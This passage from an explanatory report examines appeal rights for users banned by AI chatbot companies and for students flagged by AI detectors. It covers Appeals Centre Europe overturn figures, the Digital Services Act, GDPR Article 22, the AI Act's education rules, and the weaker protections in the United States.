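The correction rates are invented, but the example shows how the more accurate decision-maker could leave more than three times as many innocent people banned. A different model with access to new evidence might do much better than 20%. Meta could settle the matter by having people review a random sample of rejected appeals and publishing the results.

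### Overturn rates at outside bodies

The DSA also lets users take disputes to independent bodies, which have no earlier decision of their own to defend. The largest set of results is in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers disputes about six social media services between April 2025 and March 2026.

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Reviewed and overturned | 1,714 |
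| Reviewed and upheld | 1,193 |
| Decided for the user because the platform sent no content | 7,378 |

The overturn rate is 59% for reviewed cases and 88% with default decisions included. The lower figure is the better guide to errors, because a default shows only that the platform didn't produce its evidence.

Account suspensions, the closest parallel to a chatbot ban, had a lower overturn rate of 35%. But Appeals Centre Europe reviewed fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 suspensions that fell within its scope. Platforms said they couldn't find the content, or sent something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile. They may also have found it easier to send evidence in their strongest cases, which would make 35% too low. The figure also depends on which users chose to complain.

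The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives a figure for a much earlier stage. In two years, users asked platforms to reconsider 165 million moderation decisions, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. That is nearly three times Anthropic's rate, but it is little evidence that Anthropic is more accurate. The Commission's figure covers decisions about both accounts and individual posts, and someone who loses one post may have a different reason to complain from someone who loses a whole account.

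Appeals can also reveal missed misuse if victims are allowed to make them. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with 63% of the decisions to leave reported content up, compared with 52% of the decisions to remove content. Campaign groups brought many of the appeals against leaving content up, and presumably chose clear cases. An AI company could let people who report a scammer appeal if the company takes no action, though they will rarely know that the scammer used a chatbot.

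### What EU law guarantees

A user's rights under the DSA depend on the type of service. A hosting service stores information that users provide. An online platform also makes that information available to the public, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives social networks, marketplaces and app stores as examples. Prighter's *Article 20 Internal complaint-handling system* and *Article 21 Out-of-court dispute settlement* reproduce the law on complaints and out-of-court disputes described below.

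| Right | Who must provide it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A statement of reasons, including the facts relied on and any use of automation | Hosting services | Covers only action taken over information the user provided |
| A free complaint for at least six months after the decision | Online platforms | The company judges its own decision |
| An independent dispute body, free or for a nominal fee | Online platforms | The result isn't binding |

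The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this wording may allow staff to oversee the system without reading each complaint, so users may not have a right to a human reviewer. Since Hanson works from Portugal, she could have taken her case to an outside body even though Meta had ruled out another review, but that body might never have received the evidence.

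Chatbots fit these categories badly. A private conversation doesn't make anything public, so someone banned over one may have no right to a complaint under the DSA. Someone banned for publishing a customised chatbot in OpenAI's store has a stronger claim. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* confirms that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under the complaint rules, but doesn't list them. Anthropic accepts that the DSA covers some aspects of Claude.ai but not others. A ban for using Claude from an unsupported country might not even require a statement of reasons under the DSA, because the ban doesn't seem to concern information the user provided.

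*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT should count as a hosting service because it stores users' prompts, and that its customised chatbots also make it resemble a platform. If this is right, OpenAI would have to give reasons when it bans someone over a private conversation. But the paper acknowledges that legal scholars haven't agreed on how to classify even ordinary search engines.

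On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) calls this a first for an AI chatbot. From January 2027, ChatGPT will be subject to extra duties, including risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers (Burges Salmon, *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*). None of these duties gives users an individual right of appeal, and the status of the chat function remains open, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). The audits and data access could still help banned users indirectly if auditors or researchers examined a random sample of bans.

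The DSA also requires every company it covers to give users a contact point that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists an AI chat interface as that contact point, with a phone number as another option.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers private conversations as well as public posts. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies can make such decisions when a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented, but the person can then ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Losing a degree probably counts as a significant effect, but losing a free chatbot account may not.

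A university can't necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an instructor approve each score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it. An instructor who fails every student whose work scores above 80% on a detector may be drawing strongly on the score.

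The EU's AI Act treats some educational systems as high-risk, including those that evaluate learning outcomes or detect prohibited behaviour during tests. Software that watches students during an exam clearly qualifies, but a detector that reads homework might not, because homework isn't obviously a test. When a high-risk system plays a role in a decision that significantly affects someone, the Act gives that person a right to an explanation of that role. The high-risk rules were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those for educational systems until as late as December 2027.

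Anyone who thinks someone has broken the AI Act can complain to a national regulator, as SpringLex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* sets out. The regulator takes complaints into account in its supervision, but the Act doesn't guarantee that a student's mark will be restored, so the student still needs the university's own appeal or a court for that.

### Users and students in the United States

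No general federal law in the United States gives a banned chatbot user a right to an explanation, a human review or outside dispute resolution. The user depends mainly on a contract written by the company, which typically gives the company wide discretion to close accounts and limits what it must pay if it's wrong. Suing over a $20 subscription rarely makes sense, even if the user has lost months of work.

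Companies may offer more than they have to. According to OpenAI's report for 2024, the company generally lets users appeal when it terminates an account, and a human agent reviews the appeal. This is valuable, but an American user may have no way to enforce it.

American students are usually better protected than chatbot users. Public universities must respect constitutional due process, and a private university can lose in court for ignoring its own code, as Adelphi did. But if the code doesn't entitle students to see the detector's report or to have someone new hear the appeal, a private university could refuse both without breaking its rules.
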